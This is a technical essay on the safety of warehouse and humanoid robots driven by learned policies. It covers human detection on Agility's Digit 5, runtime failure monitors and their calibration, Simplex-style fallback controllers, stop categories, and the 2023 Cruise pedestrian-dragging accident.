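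When someone gets too close to Digit 5, a separate safety controller can make it move around them, stop or sit down, according to techAU. One reason for sitting is that a legged robot may fall if it stops badly. Lights and sounds indicate when the robot is about to move. Separating the controller from the software that chooses Digit's movements is a sound design, similar to the tote robot's. The important difference is that Digit's controller relies on a network to detect people. If the network misses someone, the controller will not act, however reliable its circuits are.

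Safety ratings for the computer do not establish that people are protected either. NVIDIA describes IGX Thor as having a "safety island", a processor that has its own power and clocks, is physically isolated from the main processors, and can support functions up to SIL 3. Such a rating covers hardware faults and how engineers developed the chip, so a chip can work perfectly while the network running on it fails to detect someone lying on the floor.

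Agility appears to understand this. Its first principle for using AI in safety functions is to measure how well the models perform, including how and why they fail, and to manage the remaining risk. Its second is to monitor deployed robots for underperformance and for conditions nobody anticipated during development. These are good criteria for judging Digit 5, but neither Agility's account nor the launch coverage gives a miss rate, a detection range or a performance level for human detection. NVIDIA's inspection of Digit is only a step towards certification.

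The robots' working record doesn't supply the missing evidence. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour, 46 times the upper limit of PL d. Earlier models worked those hours behind barriers, so the record provides almost no evidence about how Digit 5 will respond to people nearby.

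Agility's timetable has also moved. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* gives early 2027 as the company's previous target for full commercial availability. techAU reported that by the launch, Agility expected early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. The company expects Digit 5 to carry a CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. The mark alone does not indicate a performance level for human detection. To sell in the EU, Agility will also have to determine whether its learned detection needs assessment by a notified body.

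Until an independent body publishes or confirms an assessment, a buyer should treat "cooperatively safe" as a design goal. The buyer can ask Agility for the miss rate for each posture and lighting condition, the separation distance it calculated from the measured reaction time, and the name of the organisation that checked both.

### Hazards that separation and stopping leave open

Separation distances protect people from a moving arm whose size and speed the engineer knows, but they are poorly suited to dangerous loads. If the robot carries a 20 cm blade, the distance has to be measured from the blade's tip, and stopping the robot must not make the gripper release it. Limits on contact force do not protect against blades, because an edge can cut skin at forces far below 140 N. The practical choices are to keep blades in closed containers or ban them from the task. A ban requires a way to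 check what the gripper is holding, because the scanner only measures distance.

Stopping can make a hot liquid more dangerous. An arm that decelerates at 3.3 m/s² tilts the surface of a liquid by about 19 degrees. In a cup 8 cm across, the liquid rises about 1.4 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. If the cup is nearly full, the protective stop may throw coffee towards the person who triggered it. A lid would help more than a better scanner. Without a lid, the arm would have to brake more gently, which requires a longer separation distance.

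No separation distance protects people from the overhanging tote either. A 60 cm tote with a third of its base over the edge is stable while its contents are spread evenly. It tips if its centre of mass moves 10 cm outwards, which might happen when a picker pulls a heavy item to the front. A 10 kg tote falling 1.5 m lands at about 5.4 m/s. The protection has to act when the robot places the tote. For instance, a camera could measure the overhang and prevent the gripper from opening until the tote is far enough in. An overhang limit can be written as an explicit constraint, so a safety filter could enforce it if the measurement is reliable. A raised lip along the shelf would help even when the measurement is wrong.

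Some jobs require contact. A robot that helps someone out of a chair cannot keep a distance of 1.19 m. Contact limits can restrict the arm's force, but they don't determine whether the robot should let go, pull back or hold still when the person stumbles. In a warehouse, the integrator can often avoid handovers by having the robot put the item on a table and withdraw before the picker takes it.

People whom the sensors cannot detect remain the hardest case for the tote robot. They include the crouching picker, the person hidden behind a carried tote, and someone on a ladder, who may lean over the zone while the ladder's feet are outside it. Extra sensors, back panels and slower arms inside the shelf each cover some of these cases. For each case that remains, the safety case needs either a measurement showing that the arms cannot hurt the person, or a rule that keeps people out of that position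 and evidence that pickers follow it.

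## Monitors that detect inputs outside the validated envelope

The evidence that a robot is safe around people holds only inside the validated envelope, and the robot can leave that envelope without anyone noticing. For example, a lamp above the aisle may fail, or the policy may move the arms into a position nobody demonstrated. A runtime monitor should raise an alarm when this happens.

A simple monitor for the tote robot could check the lighting. Its signal is the camera image, and its score is how far the image's average brightness is from the usual value of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255. An engineer sets a threshold, say 40, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it. More elaborate monitors have the same four parts but read other signals, such as the policy's internal features (the numbers its network computes along the way) or its proposed movements.

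Engineers can check many limits of the envelope directly, including the load's weight, the software version and whether each camera is connected. Recognising an unfamiliar scene is much harder. Most published methods compare the scene with training data or with earlier successful runs, and neither is the same as the validated envelope. Pickers are inside the tote robot's envelope but absent from its training data. A perfect detector of anything outside the training distribution would therefore raise an alarm every time a picker entered, 4 times an hour, which the scanner already does with much simpler technology.

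Researchers usually test these monitors on how well they detect runs in which the robot did not complete its task. None of the results below measure harm to people.

### Distance from familiar data

The most direct method stores features from familiar runs and measures how far the current features are from them. If φ(x) is the list of features that a network computes from image x, the score can be the average distance to the k most similar stored examples:

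$$s(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x_j)\rVert$$

Other versions train a second network to model the familiar data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such score, logpZO. The network learns to convert familiar observations into random noise with a bell-curve distribution around zero. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's output values, which tend to be far from zero when the observation is unfamiliar.

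Xu and colleagues compared logpZO with eight other scores on four simulated tasks, and with most of them on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions included a camera that moved up 10 cm mid-run, and a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones. The best scores reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it does not flag, so guessing gives 50%. These figures use the best score for each setting, chosen after the results were known, so a builder who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

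Feature distance can also predict failure poorly. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) simulated two mobile robots closing a box. The policy completed 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three monitors based on feature distance flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, whether it failed or succeeded. They detected that the box sizes were unfamiliar, but this did not determine whether the robots could close the boxes.

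### Disagreement between successive plans

Many learned policies choose their movements partly at random and plan several at a time. With the standard settings that Agia and colleagues used, the policy plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap for 8 movements. Their monitor, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), scores how much the plans differ there.

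Comparing one old plan with one new plan would cause false alarms. If a robot can pass a pillar on either side, two random plans may differ although nothing is wrong. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time, typically 256, and compares the distributions. If half the plans in each batch go left and half go right, the distance between the batches is close to zero. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, it is large. The score is the running total:

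$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

Here k is the number of movements between plans, j is the number of times the policy has replanned by time t, and D̂ is the estimated distance between the old plans π̄ and the new plans π̃. Because the distances add up, slight jitter that continues for long enough will also trigger an alarm.

STAC caught 99% of the failures with unfamiliar boxes and flagged only 7% of the successes. But it depends on the policy becoming erratic. In another set of tests, where most failures came from policies that steadily did the wrong thing, it caught 44% of them. This is a serious weakness around people, because if the tote robot's policy treats a forearm as a strip of cardboard, its successive plans may agree as the robot's arm moves into the person.

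Reports also differ on how long sampling takes. Agia and colleagues call the time negligible for their policies, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 s for each step, about 40 times as long as logpZO takes. The tote robot's policy chooses a movement ten times a second, so the builder would have to measure the sampling time on the robot's own computer.

### Probes on the policy's internal features

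Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained probes on a VLA's internal features to estimate whether it was failing. The simpler of their two versions adds up a value between 0 and 1 at each step:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

The vector e holds features from the VLA's last layer, g is a network with one or two layers, and σ maps g's output to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the total on failed runs and lowers it on successful ones. The labels apply to whole runs, so nobody has to mark when each failure began.

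Gu and colleagues wanted a probe that would also work on tasks it had not been trained on. Across four combinations of VLA and simulator, the simpler version scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time on such tasks (this measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%). The best distance method reached 74%. On a real arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and held back three tasks at a time for testing. The simpler probe again did best. It added less than a millisecond to each step.

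Probes like these need failed runs for training. Nobody can collect 30 runs in which the tote robot's arms strike a picker, although an engineer could use a dummy in the picker's place.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid the need for failures. They label each moment of a successful run with the fraction of time remaining, so the label falls from 1 to 0, and fit a linear probe that predicts it from the features of π0.5. If ζ̂ is the probe's estimate and μ is the average length of a successful run, the score is

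$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\Big(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\Big)$$

A placement by the tote robot takes 60 s, so the expected fraction remaining after 30 s is 0.5. If the probe estimates 0.8, the score is 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule. The score would be close to zero if the robot stayed on schedule while its arm pressed someone's hand against the shelf.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful simulated runs and tested it on 600 others, half of them failures. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, it detected 19% of the failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

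### A second model that checks the scene

A separate model can also monitor the camera images and report whether the task is going well. Agia and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, in this role. When it received only the current image, it flagged every run in the box-closing tests, including the successful ones. With a video of the run so far, it detected 77% of failures and wrongly flagged 9% of successes. Newer models may do better, but accuracy in this test depended heavily on giving the model enough context.

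In tests with a real robot pushing a chair, GPT-4o and STAC together detected all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. The combination works because GPT-4o can detect when a robot is steadily doing the wrong thing, while STAC detects erratic movements sooner.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a smaller model specifically for monitoring. The model learned first from 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings, then from a few episodes in which people had marked the phases, failures and completions. In use, it receives only the instruction and the camera images. Its average precision at detecting failures was 46% with 52 marked episodes and 72% with 100. (Average precision is roughly the share of flagged moments that are real failures, averaged over possible thresholds.) More examples of failure helped, but robot developers usually lack them. The monitor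 triggered no unnecessary recoveries in 40 real trials of packing reels, though the true rate could still be up to 7% per trial.

The table compares results where the studies report both kinds of error. GPT-4o received video in each case.

| Monitor and test | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance (CLIP, an image model), unfamiliar boxes | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
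| STAC, unfamiliar boxes | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| GPT-4o, unfamiliar boxes | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| STAC, real chair | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o, real chair | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| STAC with GPT-4o, real chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| Progress Probe, simulated tasks | 64% | 5% | 60% of the episode |
| SAFE (simpler version), same tasks | 77% | 5% | 75% of the episode |

These times are far too long to protect someone from a moving arm. GPT-4o took an average of 14.0 s to respond, and the tote robot's separation formula would require a distance of 37 m for a reaction time of 14 s. The probes compute their scores almost instantly, but they can't flag a problem until the run starts to look wrong.

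### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a monitor's threshold from successful runs alone. In its simplest form it has four steps.

1. Run the finished policy under the conditions of use and collect n successful runs.
2. Record the highest score that the monitor gives at any moment of each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest.
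4. Use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 50 runs and α at 5%, the position is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th score. The highest score from another successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions in the combined list, and it exceeds the threshold only in the top two. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 2/51, or 3.9%.

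The exact guarantee is that

$$P(\text{alarm at any time during a new successful run})\le\alpha$$

provided that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable. This means that every order of the runs is equally likely, so nothing about the scores would reveal which run came last. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution or the quality of the monitor.

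The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 50 runs, about 28% of sets produce a monitor with a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 5% produce one with a rate above 9%. Agia and colleagues had only 10 calibration runs for the chair, too few to support a bound below 1/11, or about 9%.

A single threshold is often too crude, because scores naturally rise and fall during a task. The tote robot's score might jump whenever a tote touches the shelf. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes over time. To build one, an engineer can use some of the runs to calculate the usual score and its usual spread at each moment. For each remaining run, the engineer then records the most spreads its score ever rises above the usual score, and applies steps 3 and 4 to those numbers. The guarantee still covers the whole run.

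The guarantee does not limit missed hazards, because a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it for every α. Agia and colleagues point out that a guarantee on detecting failures would need failed runs for calibration as well as successful ones. Those failed runs would also have to resemble future failures, which an engineer can't promise for hazards nobody has thought of.

Even the bound on false alarms fails when conditions change. Xu and colleagues calibrated thresholds on familiar runs of their real robots and then changed the scene. In some cases the monitors flagged nearly all the successful runs. The robots had completed those runs more slowly and less smoothly, so the alarms had some basis, but the bound no longer held. Agia and colleagues found a less obvious mismatch when they calibrated on human demonstrations instead of the policy's own runs. False alarms rose significantly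 because the policy does not move exactly as its demonstrators did.

The threshold also depends on which runs are counted as successful. Agia and colleagues removed runs in which the robots closed the box but jittered while doing so. Keeping those runs would raise the threshold and make the monitor less sensitive to jitter later. For the tote robot, an engineer would have to remove every placement that left a tote overhanging.

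### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose one episode in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 90% of hazardous episodes and gives false alarms in 5% of harmless ones. These detection and false-alarm rates are better than most results in the table above. The expected numbers in 10,000 episodes are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous episodes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless episodes | 500 | 9,499 |

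Only about one alarm in 560 is real. If an episode is one placement by the tote robot, each robot produces 3 false alarms an hour and the fleet produces 1.5 million a year. People usually respond to a monitor with this many false alarms by ignoring it or making it less sensitive, as Uber did by adding a braking delay to the Tempe car.

Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the monitor misses more hazards. Even if the detection rate stayed at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration would need more than 11,000 successful runs to support that rate.

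The benefit has a limit too. A monitor that misses 10% of hazardous episodes can reduce risk at most tenfold. If the tote fleet has 3,000 hazardous placements a year, at least 300 remain. Each robot would still have 6 hazardous placements in 10,000 hours, while PL d allows a safety function at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. (The two rates do not count quite the same thing, but the gap is a factor of 600.)

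The full tenfold reduction requires every alarm to come in time and every response to work. If d is the share of hazards detected and e is the share of those in which the response prevents the harm, the fraction of the risk that remains is

$$1-d\,e$$

With d at 90% and e at 50%, 55% of the risk remains. The Progress Probe shows how much timing matters. In its test, only 19% of failures had raised an alarm by halfway through the episode, so the rest would have had no warning if the harm had occurred at that point.

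### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A distance monitor can give a higher score to harmless new wallpaper behind the shelves than to a hand among familiar totes, because the wallpaper changes much more of the camera image. Suppose a network divides the image into 196 patches, computes features for each patch and averages them. If a hand covers 4 patches and changes the features of each by 1 unit, the average moves by 4/196, or 0.02. If wallpaper covers 100 patches and changes each by only 0.25 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.13, so the monitor's score is about six times as high. Real networks combine information between patches, which may make the hand more prominent, but many methods include averaging. Bhardwaj and colleagues, for example, average the activity of π0.5 across its tokens before applying the probe.

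A monitor can also miss a hazard that appeared in its training data. If some demonstrations ended with a tote hanging over the edge of the shelf, a monitor trained on them will classify an overhanging tote as normal. Conversely, a change too small for a person to notice can strongly affect a policy. Agia warns that seemingly indistinguishable shifts may take a policy outside the range where its training data supports reliable behaviour.

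For each hazard on the list, an engineer therefore needs to measure how often the monitor raises an alarm when the hazard is present, and how often it does so when something equally conspicuous but harmless is present. For a hand, the harmless object could be a glove-sized piece of packaging at the same place on the shelf.

### Theoretical limits

Some hazards are impossible to detect reliably from a given signal. Let P be the distribution of signals in familiar, harmless situations and Q the distribution when a particular hazard is present. If the monitor's false-alarm rate under P is α, its detection rate d under Q satisfies

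$$d\le\alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of signals. The signals that trigger the alarm are one such set, so the detection rate d can exceed the false alarm rate α by at most TV. Suppose a hand is usually hidden behind a tote, and the total variation distance between images with and without the hand is 0.1. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can then detect the hand at most 15% of the time, however much data its developers collect. A second camera with a clear view of the hand would raise this limit, because the signal would then include that camera's images.

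Learning a monitor is difficult even when the hazard is clearly visible, because familiar data specify P but contain no information about Q. A monitor that responds to unusual colours and one that responds to unusual shapes may have the same false-alarm rate, and the familiar data do not show which will detect the next hazard. No monitor can detect every possible Q, because it will miss any hazard that produces only signals for which it raises no alarm. Developers therefore have to assume something about how hazards will differ from familiar scenes, and a safety case should state that assumption so that an assessor can challenge it.

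Scores based on probability can also be unusually low for an unfamiliar observation, and a monitor that flags only high scores will miss it. Suppose the network behind a score like logpZO converts each observation into 1,000 noise values, each with a variance of 1, and the score is the sum of their squares. For familiar observations, the score is usually close to 1,000 and almost always between 850 and 1,150. An observation converted into all zeros is extremely unusual, but its score is 0, so the monitor would rank it as the most familiar observation possible. In principle, a featureless image from a faulty camera could score close to 0. Flagging unusually low scores as well would catch such observations.

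### Monitors that share the policy's blind spots

A monitor that reads the policy's features can only detect differences that the policy's network preserves. If the network computes the same features for a forearm and a strip of cardboard, any score based on those features will be the same for both, however well the monitor is trained.

Experiments suggest milder versions of this problem. In real-robot tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe did worst when the robot had to pour coffee beans without spilling any. (They report an AUROC of 0.26 for this task, but their six-task average of 0.78 would require about 0.62, so 0.26 may be a misprint.) They attribute this to a spill occupying a small part of the image, which may barely change the network's activity. A fingertip at the edge of a shelf is also small. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts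 about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

A second model with its own network avoids some of these weaknesses but may share others, because it may have started from the same pretrained model as the policy or may use the same camera. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1% of hazards. If half of each monitor's misses instead happen because the camera's view is blocked, and the rest are independent, both miss about 5.3%. Using two monitors can also raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 10% if each has a rate of 5%.

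An assessor should ask what the monitor and the policy share, from the lens to the training data. A depth sensor above the aisle would probably add more protection than a third model using the same images.

### Monitors that can switch protection off

NVIDIA's Safety AI Monitor checks the person detector in the company's trailer-loading example. In that example, a safety processor mutes a forklift's own protection only while the forklift is inside the trailer and cameras on the building detect nobody in the loading area. The processor turns the protection back on when a worker enters the area. Without muting, the forklift's sensors can register the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, which makes the forklift crawl or stop.

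This arrangement relies on the cameras working. The Safety AI Monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections, image faults and inputs unlike the detector's training data. If a light goes out or steam covers a lens, the monitor sends an alert and the processor restores the forklift's own protection until conditions recover. False alarms do little harm because the forklift only goes back to working slowly, so NVIDIA can use a sensitive threshold. NVIDIA publishes neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the monitor.

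The monitor reports poor conditions, but a network can also miss someone when the lights are on and the lenses are clean. For example, it may fail to recognise a worker because of the way they are crouching beside a pallet. If the image otherwise looks normal, the monitor may raise no alarm, and the forklift's protection stays muted.

Muting makes such a miss much more serious. Suppose the external cameras miss one entry in 1,000 and the forklift's own protection fails at one entry in 4 million. If the cameras can only add stops, the forklift's own protection is always on, so a worker is unprotected at no more than one entry in 4 million. If the cameras can mute that protection, a worker is unprotected at one in every 1,000 entries made during muting. A Safety AI Monitor that caught 90% of those misses would reduce this to one in 10,000, which is still 400 times the rate with the protection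 on.

The muting design can still be acceptable if its builder demonstrates low enough miss rates for the whole chain of cameras, network, monitor and processor, since all of these are then part of a safety function. An assessor should also ask what happens if messages stop arriving. The safest rule is that permission to mute expires after a fraction of a second unless the cameras renew it, so that a lost message restores the protection. The NVIDIA monitor's check for dropped connections serves a similar purpose, but it has to detect the fault first.

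A monitor that can only add stops needs much less evidence. If it fails, the tote robot's scanner and protective stop still work, so the safety case can leave the monitor out. The builder still has to check whether the extra stops create hazards, which depends on how the robot stops.

Such a monitor could also help the warehouse company find hazards that nobody has listed. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per placement, the fleet would produce about 80 false alarms a day. One person could review recordings of all of these and any real alarms, and add any new hazards to the hazard analysis.

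## Stopping safely when a monitor fires

An alarm from a runtime monitor only helps if the robot then does something safe. For the tote robot, stopping is usually the right response, but any stop has to begin while there is still room to complete it. Some robots are also dangerous when they stand still or lose power.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

Engineers can use an unverified controller if they pair it with a simpler, verified one. Lui Sha described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. In the tote robot, the policy is the unverified controller, and a short program that brakes the arms is the verified one. A decision module passes on the policy's commands until it has to switch to the braking program.

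Switching to a trusted controller is sound only if it happens while the state is still recoverable, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule at that moment, and recoverable if the trusted controller, starting from there, can keep every later state admissible too. In an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

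For an arm moving at speed v towards a pillar at distance d, with brakes that decelerate it at a, the state is recoverable if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

The tote robot's arms brake at 3.3 m/s², so they can stop in time from up to 1.0 m/s when the pillar is 15 cm away and from up to 0.63 m/s when it is 6 cm away. The decision module has to switch earlier, because at 1.0 m/s the arm travels 10 cm in the 0.1 s before the brakes act and, if the module checks every 0.05 s, up to another 5 cm between checks. At that speed, the module should therefore switch when the pillar is 30 cm away.

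Where no formula describes the recoverable states, the decision module can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it ends safely. Auto GCAS, a system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, does this with a pilot, rather than a learned policy, as the untrusted controller. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path would meet the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft dropped more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds before Auto GCAS rolled it level and pulled it up.

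ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies the idea to aviation, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It lets a designer use a function not developed to aviation standards, such as a neural network, if the designer assures the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that checks their input data. The designer also has to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, and may use the system only where the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. The tote robot would not meet that last condition when a picker crouches below its scanner, where the monitor can't detect them, or when the arm has already pinned a picker and the fallback can only brake.

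The guarantee also requires the trusted controller and the decision module to run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, which is why those parts need the performance level. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that safe switching depends on how well engineers have characterised the recoverable region. For a pillar, they need to know only the arm's speed and brakes, but for a person they also need to know where the person is and how fast that person might move.

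### Choosing a stop category

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's own arms, and the right-hand column below applies them to the tote robot.

| Category | What happens | Main drawbacks | Use on the tote robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the brakes engage | The arm may leave its path, the brakes wear, and the robot needs a restart | A fault in the safety controls, or an arm that moves when it should be still |
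| 1 | The motors slow the arm in a controlled way, then power goes off | The robot needs a restart | The emergency stop button |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm in a controlled way and power stays on | A safety function has to check that the arm stays still | Someone entering the zone, or a monitor alarm |

A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors so they can no longer push the arm. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joints still keep turning through inertia until friction in the brakes stops them. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its planned path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises against this category unless it is unavoidable, because it wears the brakes.

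At 4 entries an hour, each tote robot makes 20,000 protective stops a year, so brake wear and restarts matter. If powering up took a minute, the robot would make about 4 fewer placements an hour with category 0 or 1 stops than with category 2. The integrator should therefore use category 2 for ordinary entries, provided the safety controller blocks the policy's commands during the stop and cuts the power if the arms move anyway. The integrator also has to measure the stopping distance in every category that an entry could trigger, and use the longest to set the protective zone.

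### What a late alarm costs

If a monitor starts the brakes t seconds after the first abnormal input, the distance the tool travels before it comes to rest is

$$x = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.0 m/s with a 1 s delay, the tool travels 1.00 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking, for a total of 1.15 m. With a 0.1 s delay, the total is 0.25 m.

With a one-second reaction time, the separation formula gives 3.5 m, more than the width of a 3 m aisle. A monitor this slow cannot replace separation monitoring, however accurate it is.

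The monitor can still be useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a camera that has shifted on its mount or a tote starting to hang over the edge of a shelf. The robot can also slow down in situations the monitor will probably have to judge. At 0.25 m/s, with a one-second delay, the robot travels 26 cm before stopping.

### When stopping causes harm

Suppose a 1.7 m tall humanoid that balances actively topples like a rigid pole when it loses power. Its head would hit the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 m/s, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. If it was leaning by 2 degrees when it lost power, it would be leaning by about 20 degrees a second later. It could fall on anyone within 1.7 m, including the person whose approach triggered the stop.

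Category 0 is therefore a last resort for such a robot. It could instead stop walking and keep balancing, which resembles a category 2 stop. It could sit down, as Agility's Digit 5 can, or fold at the hips and knees so that its body sinks over its feet. Switching off the power once it is down makes the whole sequence a category 1 stop. All three responses need working motors and balance software, which makes that software part of the trusted controller. A PL d rating for the circuit that triggers the sit does not establish that the robot will reach the floor without falling. A buyer should ask for the results of trials that triggered the stop at every point in the robot's stride, on ramps and with its heaviest load, including how often it fell.

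An arm that stays upright can also do harm by stopping, because if it is pressing someone against a shelf, its brakes hold it there. At ISO's chest stiffness of 25,000 N/m, an arm that has compressed a chest by 1 cm keeps pressing with 250 N, well above the 140 N limit for clamping. Backing off by 1 cm would remove that force. A sensible fallback after contact is therefore to retreat slowly by a few centimetres along the path the arm has just taken, with a limit on its force. Colleagues also need a way to release the brakes by hand in case the retreat fails.

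The safe way to stop also depends on what the robot is holding. If the gripper needs power to hold on, a category 0 stop drops the tote. A gripper that a spring keeps closed would prevent this. A hot pan is harder, because a robot that freezes while holding one leaves it within a child's reach. Putting the pan down would be better, but the fallback would then depend on perception again to find a clear, heatproof surface.

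### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a fallback that depended on perception made an accident worse. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still under it, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to Cruise's summary of the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. She survived with severe injuries.

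Cruise designed its software to pull over after some crashes to reduce risk and disruption in traffic, with the response depending on the type of crash, according to a company filing reported by Fortune (2023). The software classified this collision as a side impact. The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis formed part of the commissioned report, found three errors behind the decision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged its own position.

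Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to the company's description of the defect, as quoted by NHTSA.

Under the Simplex condition, pulling over is a safe fallback only from states where nobody is under or against the car. The software had to check this with the same perception system that had just failed to locate a pedestrian. A robot with several fallbacks has the same problem whenever choosing one requires it to understand the scene. After a collision, the default should be to stay still until a person has checked the scene.

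The small retreat that frees someone from the tote robot's arm is an exception to that default, but it relies on much simpler information. Force sensors in the joints detect that the arm is pressing on something, and the arm moves only through space it has just occupied. The engineer should still test the retreat with a dummy both in front of the arm and behind it, because the arm could press on a second person as it backs away.

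### Policies that learn to stop or back away

Researchers are also trying to teach policies to stop safely. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tested VLAs retrained not to carry out a particular task. In simulation, they let the original policy start the task before handing control to the retrained one. Some retrained policies never switched on a stove when they started from the usual position, but did so in nearly every run when they took over early and in every run when they took over halfway. Others did not finish placing a bottle but dropped it.

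Their own method, SAFI, trains the policy to hold still instead of continuing a prohibited task. They took demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaced the operator's movements with a command to hold the arm still and keep the gripper as it was. They then trained the policy on these altered recordings together with unaltered recordings of permitted tasks. After a takeover, the original policy finished the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs and the SAFI policy in 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. On two of the three sets of tasks, the held object ended up an average of 3.1 cm from its position at the takeover, and the policy still completed 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks. When trained without the recordings of permitted tasks, it completed none of those tasks.

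These are good results for one VLA in simulation, from a single training run per task. But Liu and colleagues included only tasks on which a scripted hold had already prevented both completion and accidents. On those tasks, a few lines of ordinary code could have done the same once an alarm had fired, and the tote robot already has such code. SAFI also needs the prohibited task to be specified in advance, so it would not help with a picker's arm that nobody had listed as a hazard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may need to move in a controlled way, not just hold still, when an object is unstable or contact has already begun.

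*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the robot back to an earlier position. It adds two networks to an unmodified VLA. One uses the last three sets of camera images, the joint positions and the VLA's proposed movement to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it will happen. It makes separate estimates for the robot's body (collisions, jams and uncontrolled motion) and for objects (drops and knock-overs). About once a second, the other network chooses whether to carry on, save the arm's present position as a waypoint, or roll back. In a rollback, the robot picks the saved waypoint with the lowest estimated risk, plans a collision-free path to it, and lets the VLA try again. The VLA's movements are partly random, so it may do something different the second time.

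Lou and colleagues ran 24 simulated tasks 16 times each. The share of runs with a body hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 8.3% to 3.6% for π0.5. Task success for OpenVLA-OFT barely changed, from 67.7% to 68.2%. On three tasks with real arms, run 25 times each, hazards fell by about 78%. With π0, 16.6% of runs had a body hazard when the robot only chose a new movement from where it was, compared with 5.2% when it also moved back. A version that simply stopped when it predicted a hazard almost never finished a task.

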